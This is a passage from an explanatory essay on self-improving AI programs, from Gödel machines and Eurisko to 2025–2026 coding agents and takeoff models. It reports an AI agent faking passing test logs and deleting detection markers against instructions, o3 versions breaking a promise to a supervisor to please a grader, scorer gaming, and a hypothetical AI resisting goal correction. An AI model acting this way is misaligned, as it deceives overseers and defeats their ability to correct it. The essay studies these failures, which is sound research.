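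Their system also scores each version by a low estimate of its pass rate instead of the raw rate. The estimate takes account of how little evidence there is, so a version cannot win on a lucky start alone. By the formula in their paper, a version that has passed all 3 of its tasks gets about 0.47, while one that has passed 80 out of 100 gets about 0.73.

A program that keeps its old versions can correct its mistakes later. In the example with 100 separate tasks, a single bad change is almost impossible to detect, but after thirty proposals the program has lost about 16 points on average. That is more than twice the standard error, so a comparison with the original version would usually reveal the decline, and the program could go back.

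Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist who works on self-improving programs, had used this idea in the 1990s. His "success-story algorithm" occasionally reviewed a program's changes to itself and undid those that had not been followed by a lasting rise in the rate of reward. Because it judged changes by their long-run effects, it could keep a change whose only benefit was to make later changes better.

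Retesting can also keep a program from saving a version that scored well only by luck. *Towards Smarter and Safer Self-Improving AI* (Jaiswal, 2026) describes AI agents that ran experiments to improve simulated robots. On a task that involved picking up a nut, the success rate sometimes jumped during training, but the gains didn't last until the end of training or show up in a separate evaluation.

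### Schmidhuber's Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, also designed a machine that would avoid noisy tests by using proof. It can rewrite any part of its software, but only after it has proved that the rewrite is useful. The Gödel machine is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed how formal statements can refer to themselves.

The machine starts with an ordinary problem solver, which deals with the outside world, and a proof searcher, which runs alongside it. The searcher has a set of axioms that describe the hardware, the machine's own starting code, what its makers know about the environment, and the rules of arithmetic and probability. The axioms also state the machine's goal as a utility function, a formula that gives every situation a value. A typical one is the total reward that the machine can expect from now until the end of its life:

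*u = E[r(now) + … + r(T)]*

Here *r* is the reward at each moment, *T* is the end of the machine's life, and *E* means the expected value. The machine then works as follows:

1. The proof searcher runs many small programs that write proofs. It gives more time to those that it rates as more probable at the outset, which are usually the shorter ones.
2. One of these programs writes a candidate rewrite and tries to prove a theorem about it.
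3. The machine checks whether the theorem has the required form, *u(switch at time t) > u(do not switch at time t)*.
4. If it does, and there is still time to act, the machine runs the rewrite. The rewrite may replace anything in the software, including the proof searcher.

"Do not switch" means letting the old program continue, including its search for better rewrites. Suppose today's rewrite is worth 10 units but would rule out one worth 50 that the machine would find by waiting a week. The theorem about today's rewrite is then false, and the machine waits. Schmidhuber concluded that any rewrite the machine carries out is "globally optimal", because switching to it beats continuing the search.

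The proof must also account for every later self-modification that the rewrite makes possible or prevents, so the machine doesn't need a separate system to evaluate its own judgment. It also doesn't need to calculate exact utilities. It may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of part of the proof searcher is worth the short time it takes, even without knowing how much reward will follow.

"Globally optimal" is still a weaker claim than it sounds, because the theorem compares a rewrite only with what this particular searcher would find if it kept searching. A much better program hardly affects the comparison if the searcher would need a billion years to find it.

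The theorem also takes the axioms and the utility function as given. If the axioms say that a robot's battery lasts ten hours when it lasts two, the machine can validly prove that a disastrous rewrite is useful. If the axioms contradict one another, the machine can prove anything. And if the utility function rewards only pressing a lever as fast as possible, the machine may delete most of its own intelligence, including the proof searcher, to save time.

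Nobody has built a useful Gödel machine, partly because of a limit that Gödel discovered. Any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and a Gödel machine must ignore an improvement if it can't prove that the improvement helps. Schmidhuber wasn't worried by this, since people can't prove such things either. But engineers adopt changes every day without proof, because the changes did well in tests.

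In principle, a Gödel machine could also use test results to prove that a rewrite has a higher expected reward, because its axioms can cover probability. But it would need an axiom that connects test results to future rewards. To write that axiom, its designers would still have to know how far to trust a test, which is difficult.

The search would also take extremely long. Schmidhuber showed that his initial searcher is slower than the best proof-writing program by no more than a constant factor, but that factor can be huge. If the best program has 50 instructions, each chosen from 10 possibilities, the factor is 10<sup>50</sup>. The machine could later speed up its searcher, but it has to find the first useful proof with the slow one. Schmidhuber's paper ends with the practical question of which theorems to build in from the start so that the machine doesn't have to rediscover them.

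AI has become far better at proving theorems since 2003, which makes the search less of an obstacle. The axioms remain a problem, because nobody has a formal description of a software company or a laboratory from which a machine could prove that a new version of itself would work better there. If the machine is a large neural network, there is also no known method to prove what changing its billions of weights would do to its general ability.

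Yampolskiy judged this kind of proof search infeasible in practice. Some later systems, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine and the Huxley-Gödel Machine, use measured scores instead of proofs.

### When the goal itself can change

A Gödel machine may even rewrite its utility function, but only if it can prove that the new function is better according to the old one. Schmidhuber used this rule to answer the worry that the machine might adopt a bogus goal that promised huge, easy rewards. Switching to such a goal would be a loss according to the old one.

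The rule matters because a program that changes its goal also changes the standard by which it judges every later edit. Suppose a program's goal is to write code that is both fast and easy to read, and a faulty edit removes "easy to read". From then on, edits that make the code slightly faster but unreadable count as improvements. A proposal to restore the old goal counts as a setback because it would lead to slower code, so the loop can't repair the mistake.

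Yudkowsky wanted the AI to protect its current goals in much the same way. An AI that wants people to be safe can predict that people would be less safe if it stopped wanting this, so it has a reason to reject the change. He thought this protection would last longer than locking the goals so that the AI couldn't edit them, as the AI researcher Douglas Lenat had done with part of Eurisko, an early self-modifying program. A lock might work while the AI was young, but Yudkowsky argued that nobody could permanently force a goal on an AI able to rewrite all of its own code.

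For the early stages, he proposed a simple ban on any change that refers directly to the goal system. The ban would relax only as the AI became able to predict the effects of such changes. He also distinguished a goal from the code that represents it. An AI can sensibly rewrite that code to make it faster or more reliable without changing the goal.

A program that judges changes to itself by its current goals also preserves any mistakes in those goals. Yudkowsky gives the example of an AI with three goals, one of which its programmers want to remove. The AI predicts that it will pursue all three if it refuses the change and only two if it agrees. Refusing is better by its current goals, so it resists the correction.

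His solution was to make the AI treat its goals as uncertain. Its stated goals would be its best guess about something outside itself. The AI would then take what the programmers said as evidence about the right goal, and a correction as useful information.

He illustrated this with 100,000 imagined worlds. In 90,000 of them, a given action is good, and the programmers mistakenly object to it in only 9. In the other 10,000, the action is bad, and they object in 9,000. If the AI hears an objection, it is almost certainly in a world where the action is bad, so its confidence that the action is good falls from 90% to about 0.1%.

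Yudkowsky warned that adding probabilities wasn't enough. If the AI defined the right goal as whatever the programmers approved of, it might try to control their approval. In one of his imagined conversations, an AI whose goal is to satisfy its programmer proposes rewiring the programmer's brain for maximum satisfaction.

He therefore wanted the AI to consider where its goals had come from and what its makers had intended. If someone means to type "friendly" and types "frqendly", the stray letter is a mistake, not a new intention. An AI that understood this could treat a programming error, or a random fault in its memory, as a departure from what its makers intended. On this proposal, the reference point becomes the intention behind the code instead of the code that states the goal.

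This approach handles correction better than a fixed utility function, but it depends on the AI already caring about its makers' intentions and interpreting them well. If a change damages that concern, the AI loses its reason to accept a repair. Yudkowsky accepted this, writing that "you've already lost" if the AI stops wanting to be friendly.

He also suggested safeguards that didn't rely on the AI's cooperation. One was to keep versions of the AI with the original goals and use them to look for problems in later versions. Another was a "flight recorder", a tamper-proof record of every input, so that investigators could reconstruct the AI's state at any past moment. A full check would take as much computing as the AI had used in its whole life, so he recommended frequent snapshots for projects without that much computing power.

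Snapshots are easy to make today, but the rest of the proposal is harder to apply. Yudkowsky imagined an AI that could find and inspect the goals in its own design. A large language model has no explicit list of goals. Whatever aims it has are encoded in weights that nobody can read like a program, so its developers mostly have to infer its aims from its behaviour. They may miss a change in those aims if the behaviour they test stays the same.

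### Scorers as a ceiling and as a target

In practice, most self-improving systems of 2026 rely on tests and judges. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues argue in a blog post about their system that the test used to score such a system limits how good it can become. Once every candidate does well on a test, the scores no longer show which one is best. The search stalled when this happened in their experiments with a fixed scorer.

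Iacob and colleagues let the scorer, or judge, improve too. If the judge could change at any time, a higher score would no longer show improvement, so their design keeps each judge fixed for a period called an epoch. At the end of the epoch, the system tests new judges against the current one on examples with known answers, such as papers that people had accepted or rejected. If a new judge wins, the system erases every score that depended on the old one, so that it never compares scores from different judges.

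The known answers limit how much accuracy can fall when one judge replaces another. The largest possible drop is twice the maximum measurement error. For example, if every judge's measured accuracy is within 3 points of its true accuracy, a replacement can be at most 6 points less accurate than the judge it replaces.

On DeepSWE, a software engineering benchmark, the system's best coder passed 82.1% of the held-out tasks, compared with 75.0% for a similar search with a fixed scorer. These percentages are consistent with a test of only 112 trials, in which case the 7-point gap would be less than one and a half standard errors if the two samples are treated as separate. But the new coder also did better in two further comparisons where the underlying model could reason for longer, and the new search kept finding better coders after the fixed-scorer search had stopped. This is fairly good evidence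 that a fixed test can limit a search, though the size of the benefit from letting the test change is uncertain.

Known answers keep the judge from drifting, but they limit it too, because a quality that nobody recorded in them can't be rewarded. Judges also have biases. Some of the AI reviewers in these experiments accepted AI-written papers up to 1.91 times as readily as human-written ones. The researchers reduced this bias by collecting AI-written papers that an old reviewer had accepted and rewarding new reviewers for rejecting them, while still testing the reviewers on the known answers.

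A program can also learn to raise its score without doing the job better. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* reports that current AIs routinely do this, for example by writing the expected test answers directly into their code or playing down problems with their work. It can also happen without deception. In one of Jaiswal's experiments, a robot had to insert a plug, and a change that made it push deeper raised its reward but lowered its success rate.

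A program that has learned to please its scorer in general is harder to detect. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research and at OpenAI studied this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes is rewarded by its grader, the automatic process that scores its answers. When the grader rewards exactly what the developers want, a model that seeks reward behaves identically to one that shares the developers' aims, so ordinary scores can't distinguish them.

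The researchers set the grader's criteria against the developers' wishes by giving two copies of a model further training on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other learned the reverse. If the first copy then puts finishing the task ahead of honesty more often than the second does, the model is following the grader. The researchers didn't use the prompt to tell the model what the grader rewards, because a capable model might not believe it or might suspect a test.

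They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of reinforcement learning, before any safety training. In one test, the model promised a supervisor not to use a certain tool and then found that it needed the tool to finish its task. This is how often it broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
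|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 points to 78. The model's tendency to side with the grader on harmless choices of coding style also rose during training, on average across 14 evaluations, though the trend was stronger in some than in others. As a check, the researchers tested a version of another model, gpt-oss-120b, that had been trained to cheat on tests. It shifted towards the grader by an average of 86 points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version.

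These results show that training a model against a grader can make it focus more on satisfying the grader. They don't show how strongly a finished product seeks reward, because the o3 versions had no safety training. This focus on the grader is a worse problem for a self-improvement loop than a test that has become too easy, because scores on an easy test stop rising and developers can see that they need a new one. If a model has learned to satisfy its grader, its scores may keep rising, and the loop will keep changes that it should reject.

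Højmark and colleagues recommend checking for reward-seeking throughout training. Their method lets developers compare successive versions without relying on their scores. It can help them detect when a rising score has become less trustworthy, though it can't show whether a new version is better at its task.

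## What happened when self-modifying programs were built: Eurisko and its successors

Douglas Lenat had a self-modifying program called Eurisko running at Stanford University more than twenty years before Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which existed only on paper. Eurisko won a national tournament, and it later became a test case in the takeoff debate because its self-improvement did not continue.

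Eurisko grew out of AM, the Automated Mathematician, which Lenat wrote for his doctorate. AM started with 115 concepts from set theory and a few hundred heuristics, or rules of thumb about what to try next. One heuristic was to look for examples of any new concept, and another was to look at extreme cases. By altering and combining its concepts, AM reached natural numbers, multiplication, prime numbers and Goldbach's conjecture, which holds that every even number above two is the sum of two primes. After about 200 discoveries, it found little else of value. Johnson (1984) reports in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* that the share of AM's new concepts that were good fell from 62.5% to under 10%, and that it began defining concepts such as numbers that are both odd and even.

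Lenat suspected that the heuristics were the problem, because he had written them for sets and AM was now working on numbers. When he added some new ones by hand, the share of good concepts rose slightly. In Yudkowsky's later terms, AM was only weakly self-improving, because its stock of concepts grew while its heuristics stayed the same. Lenat wanted his next program to improve its heuristics too.

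### Rules that act on rules

*EURISKO* (Lenat, 1983) describes a program that stores its knowledge as "units", which are records with labelled slots. In a war game, for example, the unit for an energy gun has slots for the kind of weapon it is and for where to find its chances of hitting. Another slot holds its Worth, a score from 0 to 1000, which started at 500. Eurisko cut this to 100 after simulated battles showed that ships could carry enough armour to be immune to such guns.

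Heuristics are units as well, with their own Worth, so one heuristic can examine, alter or create another. Lenat drew no line between rules about numbers or ships and rules about rules. He gives an example involving a heuristic called H12:

1. H12 had succeeded many times, and another heuristic recommended generalising anything that often succeeds.
2. Eurisko made a more general copy of H12 by changing an "and" to an "or" in the test for whether the rule might be relevant.
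3. The copy passed this test much more often, but it turned out to be truly relevant no more often than H12 and saved no time.
4. Eurisko deleted the copy and wrote several new heuristics, each of which would have prevented the mistake. One said never to replace "and" with "or" in a heuristic's conditions. Others were more sweeping.
5. It gave each new heuristic only some chance of being followed, recorded the results, and in the end kept two.

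AM could have done something like the first four steps with a mathematical concept, but it could not have written the new heuristics. These heuristics changed how Eurisko would make later changes, which is what makes self-improvement recursive.

Eurisko could also edit some of its own program code. Lenat gave it units for 200 common functions of Lisp, the language he had written it in, and for about half of its own functions. It found that one of Lisp's two tests for equality was a faster special case of the other, and it searched its code for places to swap them. Most of the swaps to the faster test caused bugs, but a few improved the program.

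Eurisko did not have the same success with its control code, which ran the improvement loop by deciding what to work on and which rules to apply. Lenat had stored this code as units so that Eurisko could rewrite it, but every attempt produced bugs. He attributed them to the program's inadequate knowledge of programming and of how learning works.

### The Traveller tournaments

Eurisko's best-known success was in *Traveller*, a science fiction war game. In the tournament version, each player spent a trillion credits on a fleet of up to 100 ships. Players chose about 50 features for each ship, such as armour, fuel and weapons, and the rules ran to well over 100 pages. Battles were tactically simple, so the better fleet usually won.

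Lenat typed in 146 units to describe the game. Eurisko then designed fleets and simulated battles between them, each taking 2 to 30 minutes. After a battle, it compared the two fleets and proposed several general rules that would each explain the result. It checked these rules against earlier battles, and if more than one fit, it designed new fleets that followed one rule and broke the others.

Each new fleet had to beat the previous one, so the standard for comparison kept changing. It also had to beat a few randomly chosen earlier fleets, which gave some protection against slow decline. When Eurisko detected circular victories, it kept all the rules involved, lowered their Worth somewhat and tried a very different design.

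Lenat's starting fleet had 20 large ships, each with one huge gun. Most human players chose similar fleets, and the game's designers had concluded from a mathematical model that about 20 giant ships was best. Eurisko's final fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. In a typical tournament battle, Eurisko lost about 15 ships in the first exchange of fire and its opponent lost about 5, leaving 81 against 15. After three more exchanges, Eurisko had 46 ships left and its opponent had 1.

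The fleet won the 1981 national championship in California, although nobody connected with the program had ever played the game. Several opponents resigned early. The final opponent surrendered without fighting because of one tiny, very agile ship that ordinary weapons could not hit. Lenat pointed out that if Eurisko was losing, it could leave this ship in front, repair all the others and in effect restart the battle. Eurisko had found the design when a lifeboat survived round after round in an otherwise hopeless fleet.

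By the time Lenat wrote his paper, Eurisko had used 1,300 hours of computing time on fleet design. Johnson puts the number of battles at some 10,000. About every 12 hours of machine time, Lenat deleted rules that he thought wrong or undesirable and rewarded those that he understood and liked. At that rate, he stepped in about a hundred times. He divided the credit for the win 60/40 between himself and the program and wrote that neither could have won alone. Although the split is an estimate, it rules out describing the win as the work of an unaided self-improving machine.

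The organisers changed the rules for 1982 and published the final version only about a week before the tournament. Lenat told Johnson that a week would not have been long enough for the first year's search. A week was enough this time because many of Eurisko's general rules still held. One of them favoured designs that were nearly extreme. The new fleet consisted mostly of fast ships with no armour, and it won. The organisers asked Lenat not to enter again.

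The second win is the best evidence that Eurisko had become better at making improvements as well as at playing, since what it learned in one search shortened the next. But Lenat had also gained a year's experience guiding it, and a rule about extreme ship designs would not help Eurisko redesign a program.

### Loopholes and false credit

Lenat said that Eurisko mostly found loopholes in the rules, and he did not claim that it had learned anything about naval warfare. For example, a hit on a ship's crew reduced its size to the next lower power of ten, so a crew of 370 fell to 100. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit killed one person and left the ship fully staffed.

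The loopholes Eurisko found in the simulator also worked in the tournament, since both used the same rules. Lenat thought the program even benefited from its lack of common sense, because human players copied ideas from real warfare and left many possible designs untried. If a program's scorer matched the real task less closely, exploiting loopholes in the scorer would raise the program's score without improving its performance on the task.

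Eurisko also produced a rule that exploited a loophole in its scoring. H59, one of the first heuristics it wrote, soon reached a Worth of 999. Lenat and his colleagues were excited but could not see what made the rule so good. It turned out that whenever the program made a valuable conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. Johnson called it a heuristic that "had learned how to cheat", though H59 had no aims. Eurisko generated many rules, and its credit system happened to reward this one.

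This kind of fault was hard to prevent because Eurisko's rules had full access to its code and could alter any safeguard in it. Lenat finally moved a small core of code out of their reach. Another rule rated all machine-made heuristics as terrible and directed Eurisko to delete them. By luck, that rule was one of the first deleted.

### Why progress stopped

Outside war games, Eurisko did less well. In about 500 hours of work on mathematics, it evaluated 1,000 new concepts and rated 200 as interesting, including 11 useful heuristics, but none was a powerful new rule specific to set theory or number theory. Lenat thought mathematicians might already have found most of what such simple methods could discover in these fields, or that he had organised the program's mathematical knowledge too rigidly. Eurisko had more success with three-dimensional computer chips, a new field, where it found several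 useful devices. That search took about ten times as much computing as designing the fleets, and only about one in 500 plausible candidates was interesting.

Lenat's main explanation is the way a program represents concepts. AM stored each concept as a short piece of Lisp and made new concepts by editing the code. For instance, it turned its definition of "a set of sets" into "a list of lists" by replacing one word. Useful mathematical ideas are short in Lisp, so crude edits often produced another useful idea. As AM built on its discoveries, the definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and the same kinds of edits mostly produced nonsense.

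Heuristics had this problem from the start. Each consisted of a condition and an action, and many of these ran to more than a page of code. When Lenat let heuristics edit one another, the results were terrible "time after time". He spent much of the next six years splitting the code into small slots, each for one kind of test or action. The average chunk shrank from 60 lines to 3, and the edits began to work again.

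But the new notation would eventually become inadequate too. Eurisko needed about one new kind of slot for every seven heuristics it found. A program of this sort therefore has to improve its concepts, its rules and the language it states them in, and a failure in any one can stall the other two.

Lenat and Brown (1984) developed this diagnosis in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*. They traced AM's final limit to its failure to discover powerful new heuristics for the fields it opened up, and they treated representation as crucial to forming theories. They also asked where the meaning in such a program's discoveries "really resides". Some of it came from Lisp's designers. AM seemed creative while it was using up the advantages of Lisp's notation, which it could not replace.

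This account explains AM's stall better than Eurisko's, because Lenat gave it while he was still optimistic about Eurisko. It also lacks confirming experiments. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich called AM a "methodological failure" because no follow-up studies had established why it succeeded or failed. Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, gave Lenat more credit, since most AI researchers of the time did not try to explain their projects' problems at all.

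Yudkowsky cited Eurisko in his 2008 debate with Hanson. He wrote that it might still be the most sophisticated self-improving AI ever built, and that it was more recursive than humans or natural selection because it could change the rules that changed its rules. But each improvement led, on average, to less than one further improvement, so the process died out. He concluded that a program needs more than access to its own rules to keep improving itself. Eurisko's edits were either blind or produced by simple procedures, and it lacked what he called "insight", the abstract understanding that lets people skip most bad options.

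A reader objected that Yudkowsky had ignored Lenat's own explanation for why Eurisko got no further, which had led Lenat to spend decades on Cyc, a huge hand-built store of common-sense knowledge. Both explanations imply that a program with enough knowledge to propose sensible edits should get further than Eurisko did. Large language models, which have extensive knowledge of programming, later made it possible to test this.

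### Language models that edit their own software

The programs of 2025 and 2026 use tests where the Gödel machine would have used proofs. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent that rewrites itself and keeps an archive of old versions. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, including Schmidhuber, 2026) uses a different method to choose which old version to build on. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that can edit more of its own improvement process. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents AIDE², which works on an agent that does AI research. In all four, the language model stays the same and only the software around it changes.

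| Program | What could change | What stayed fixed besides the model | Who set the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's tools, instructions and way of working | The archive, the choice of parents, and the step that turns test results into instructions | Outside coding benchmarks, which the researchers chose |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | Much the same | The search method | The same two benchmarks |
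| Hyperagents | The agent that does the tasks and the agent that makes the changes | The scoring and, in the main experiments, the choice of parents | The researchers, in coding and three other fields |
| AIDE² | The research agent's search method, memory and prompts | The agent that proposes rewrites, the budget and the rule for accepting them | The researchers, who kept the deciding scores hidden |

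The Darwin Gödel Machine starts with a simple agent that can run commands and edit files. Each round goes like this:

1. The program picks a parent from the archive, favouring versions that score well and have few offspring.
2. A fixed procedure examines the parent's test results and suggests one new feature.
3. The parent adds the feature to a copy of its own code.
4. The program tests the copy on 10 coding tasks. Copies that do well go on to more tasks, up to 200.
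5. Any copy that can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scores below its parent.

The first agent solved 20.0% of tasks on SWE-bench, a collection of real problems from open-source software. After 80 rounds and about two weeks, the best agent solved 50.0%, an increase far too large to be luck on 200 tasks. On Polyglot, a benchmark that covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

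The changes were ones a competent engineer might make. The first agent could only view or replace a whole file. Later versions could view a few lines and replace one piece of text. They also made several attempts at a task and asked a model to pick the best. The improvements carried over to a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so they were not merely fitted to the quirks of one model. With Sonnet, the first agent still solved only 19.0% of tasks, while the evolved one solved 59.5%.

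The archive mattered because the best agent descended from two versions, created at rounds 4 and 56, that scored below their parents. A program that kept only immediate gains would have discarded them. When Zhang and colleagues ran the program without an archive, so that it always built on its latest working version, it did worse because one bad change made every later change harder.

Another version of the experiment helps show whether the agent became better at improving itself. The original agent wrote every modification, and the improved agents only took the tests. Scores rose at first but soon levelled off. The improved agents must therefore have been better than the original at making changes as well as solving the test problems. This is strong self-improvement in Yudkowsky's sense, though it does not show that the gains were speeding up.

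### The faked test logs

The Darwin Gödel Machine also had Eurisko's problem with false credit. *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, by Sakana AI, which helped develop the system, describes cases in which the agent wrote a log of passing results for software tests it had never run. The log then became part of the model's input, so the agent continued as if its code had passed. The fault was in the language model, which tended to imitate tool use when its input grew very long.

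The researchers tried to use self-improvement to stop the agent from imitating tool calls. They inserted markers wherever the agent really used a tool, so a marker in the model's own text indicated an imitation. They then scored each version on how well it avoided imitating tool calls and ran the program for 150 rounds. One version got a perfect score of 2.0 by removing the markers used for detection, against explicit instructions.

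Zhang and colleagues hid the detection code from the agent while it modified itself, and they found that such tricks were more common when they did not. But the markers passed through code that the agent could edit. Lenat's protected core had the same purpose as the hidden detector, and the later case shows that protecting the code that does the checking is not enough if the program can change what that code checks. The archive still recorded every edit, which let the researchers find this one quickly.

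### Why a version's score is a poor guide to its descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine is based on the assumption that an agent which scores higher on coding tasks is also better at improving itself, because self-improvement is a coding task too. Wang and colleagues tested this by comparing each agent's score in the finished family trees with the best score that any of its descendants reached.

A version's score correlated weakly with how well its best descendant did. On 60 SWE-bench tasks, the correlation was 0.285 for the Darwin Gödel Machine and 0.444 for a similar program described in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns and colleagues, 2025). At 0.285, the score accounts for only about 8% of the variation in the best descendant's performance.

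One likely reason is that a coding score measures how well a version fixes other people's software today, not how much it helps later versions. A version might gain points from a shortcut for one common kind of bug and leave nothing useful to build on. A better editing tool might add little at first but help with every later change. Another likely reason is that each version has taken only a few tests, so its score is noisy.

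The Huxley-Gödel Machine therefore judges a version by its whole family, or "clade", which is the version plus all its descendants. It adds up every test that any of them took and works out the share passed. Here is an invented example:

| Version | Its own tests | Its descendants' tests | Whole family |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 of 60 passed (50%) | 120 of 300 passed (40%) | 150 of 360 passed (42%) |
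| B | 24 of 60 passed (40%) | 156 of 300 passed (52%) | 180 of 360 passed (50%) |

A program that chooses versions only by their own scores picks A. The Huxley-Gödel Machine usually picks B, but its choice is partly random so that it keeps exploring. It also runs tests one at a time, so it can stop testing a version that keeps failing.

After Wang and colleagues removed the test results that would have given the answer away, the family measure had a correlation of 0.778 with later success. That figure gives more weight to versions that were tested more. When every version counts equally, the measure's advantage is much smaller on SWE-bench, at 0.512 against 0.406 and 0.444, but remains large on Polyglot.

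The new search produced somewhat better agents and took much less time. It raised the score on the 60 tasks from 40% to 56.7%, while the Darwin Gödel Machine reached 53.3%. That two-task difference could easily be luck. The saving in computing is more convincing because the new search used 517 processor-hours, compared with 1,231 for the same number of tests, though some of the saving came from running jobs in parallel. In a larger run on 500 tasks, the score rose from 53.2% to 61.4%. The same agent solved 40.1% of tasks that had played no part in the search, compared with 34.8% for its ancestor and 39.6% for a leading human-designed agent that used the same model.

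Wang and colleagues prove that a program could make the same choices as a Gödel machine if it knew exactly how well each version and its descendants would do. The proof relies on simplifying assumptions, such as that tests are repeatable and that proofs use no resources. Their own program can only estimate these prospects. People wrote the search method that makes it better at finding versions with good descendants, and the program cannot change that method. The final agents performed well on programming tasks, but Wang and colleagues did not measure whether they were also better than the first agent at designing successors.

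### Improving the improver

*Hyperagents* deals with this more directly. It treats coding as a special case, because getting better at coding can also make an agent better at editing its own code. An agent that gets better at writing poetry doesn't gain that benefit, so it would need another way to improve its editing. A hyperagent combines the part that does the task and the part that makes the changes in one program, and it can rewrite both.

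On coding, this did about as well as the Darwin Gödel Machine, and it did significantly better in the other fields, which included reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots. The part that makes the changes also developed useful methods, such as keeping a lasting memory and tracking each version's performance. The researchers then applied hyperagents developed on paper review and robot reward design to grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems, where they produced better graders than the initial hyperagent did. Nearly all the benefit came from the part that makes changes rather than the part that does tasks.

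This is the clearest evidence so far that a program of this kind can get better at making improvements, because it separates that skill from skill at the task. The researchers say they have not shown self-accelerating improvement.

In AIDE², a test on more difficult work, Srikanth and colleagues at Weco AI started with a simple agent that tries to improve a piece of code within a fixed budget. The tasks included training machine-learning models and designing software for other agents. A second agent, which people had developed over two years, proposed rewrites of the first. The program accepted a rewrite only if it raised the average score on data that the first agent never saw.

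In eight days, AIDE² tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven. The score rose from 0.703 to 0.778, passing the human-designed agent's 0.749. Two further runs accepted two and four rewrites. The final agent divided its effort among several strategies instead of always refining its best solution, and it gave the model short summaries instead of the full history. The summaries made its prompts about 50 times shorter on two of the outside benchmarks. Some of the other changes had no effect, including a rule for avoiding lucky high scores that never altered a choice.

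The final agent, from step 85, matched or beat the human-designed one on all four benchmarks that the researchers had kept out of the search. It had a higher deciding score than the version from step 47, but it did worse than that version on two of the four benchmarks.

The final agent also cheated less than the first. The researchers asked each agent to speed up small pieces of graphics-chip code, then checked whether the speed-up survived in a real training program. The first agent's speed-ups failed this check in 21 of 38 cases (55%), and the final agent's in 12 (32%), though the sample was small. AIDE² also repaired a faulty scoring script that it could have left alone. Hidden scores may have helped, because the agent gained nothing from tricks that worked only on the visible scores, but the researchers could not tell which rewrites were responsible.

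Srikanth and colleagues call the whole process recursive self-improvement, but the agent that proposed the rewrites never changed in the main run, so this was only weak self-improvement. They ran a separate "ignition test" to see whether an improved agent could take over that role. They did six runs of 50 steps, all starting from the version at step 47. That version proposed the rewrites in three of the runs, and the human-designed agent proposed them in the other three.

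The average final scores were almost identical, at 0.780 for the improved agent and 0.782 for the human-designed one. The improved agent got close to its final score in about 20 steps, compared with 40 for the human-designed agent, but Srikanth and colleagues considered the result inconclusive because each agent had only three runs. The result does show that the improved agent could do the job about as well as the agent that had designed it. Finding out whether it was better would take many more runs, which they judged too expensive.

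## Returns on reinvested intelligence: the mathematics of fast and slow takeoff

A program that gets better at improving itself won't necessarily improve faster, because the next improvement may be harder to find. Whether it speeds up depends on the returns on cognitive reinvestment, Yudkowsky's term for how much new ability a system gains by using its present ability to improve itself.

### The nuclear pile

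Yudkowsky introduces the idea with the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite bricks that Enrico Fermi's team ran in Chicago in December 1942. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, some of which split other atoms. The average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to is called *k*. The reaction dies away if *k* is below 1 and grows by itself if *k* is above 1. Fermi's team raised *k* by slowly pulling out a rod that absorbed neutrons. At a *k* of 1.0006, the neutron count doubled every two minutes until the team shut the pile down 28 minutes later.

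Yudkowsky didn't claim that an AI would behave like uranium. He used the pile to sort out three views of what happens when a machine reinvests its intelligence:

- With *k* below 1, there is an "intelligence fizzle". The easy discoveries go first, and returns grow only with the logarithm of the work. For example, 1,000 units of work might bring 3 units of improvement, and adding those 3 units to the next attempt would raise the gain only to 3.001. Millions of copies of an AI as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann would achieve only slightly more than one copy.
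- With *k* slightly above 1, there is an "intelligence combustion". AIs join a world economy that already grows at a fairly steady rate, and no single AI contributes more than a tiny part of the progress in computer science. Growth speeds up gradually. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to Hanson.
- With *k* well above 1, there is an "intelligence explosion". An AI can spend its gains on a larger brain, faster thinking and better basic algorithms, which people have never been able to do. Yudkowsky supports this view with evidence from human evolution.

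A process with *k* below 1 eventually stops, but it can produce many improvements first. If *k* is 0.5, each improvement leads on average to half of another, and a single improvement produces two in total, counting itself. At a *k* of 0.9 the total is 10, and at 0.99 it is 100. If *k* is just above 1, growth never stops, but it may take many rounds to become large. At 1.0006, the neutron count takes about 1,155 rounds to double.

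The length of a round matters as much as *k*. About 0.6% of the neutrons in Fermi's pile came late, from the decay of fission fragments. The immediate, or "prompt", neutrons alone gave a *k* of only 0.9946, so the reaction could grow no faster than the late ones arrived. If prompt neutrons alone had given a *k* of 1.0006, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second, and its 14 doublings would have taken 1.4 seconds instead of 28 minutes. For this reason, Yudkowsky's third case requires a high *prompt* k, meaning that the AI must be able to reinvest its gains quickly, without waiting for a new chip factory.

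*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models AI research using a similar number, which compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which further progress gets harder. When the number is below 1, the effects of feedback weaken from one development cycle to the next. Above 1, they accumulate, but once research is very fast, the length of a cycle limits how quickly they build up.

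### Proportionality and recalcitrance

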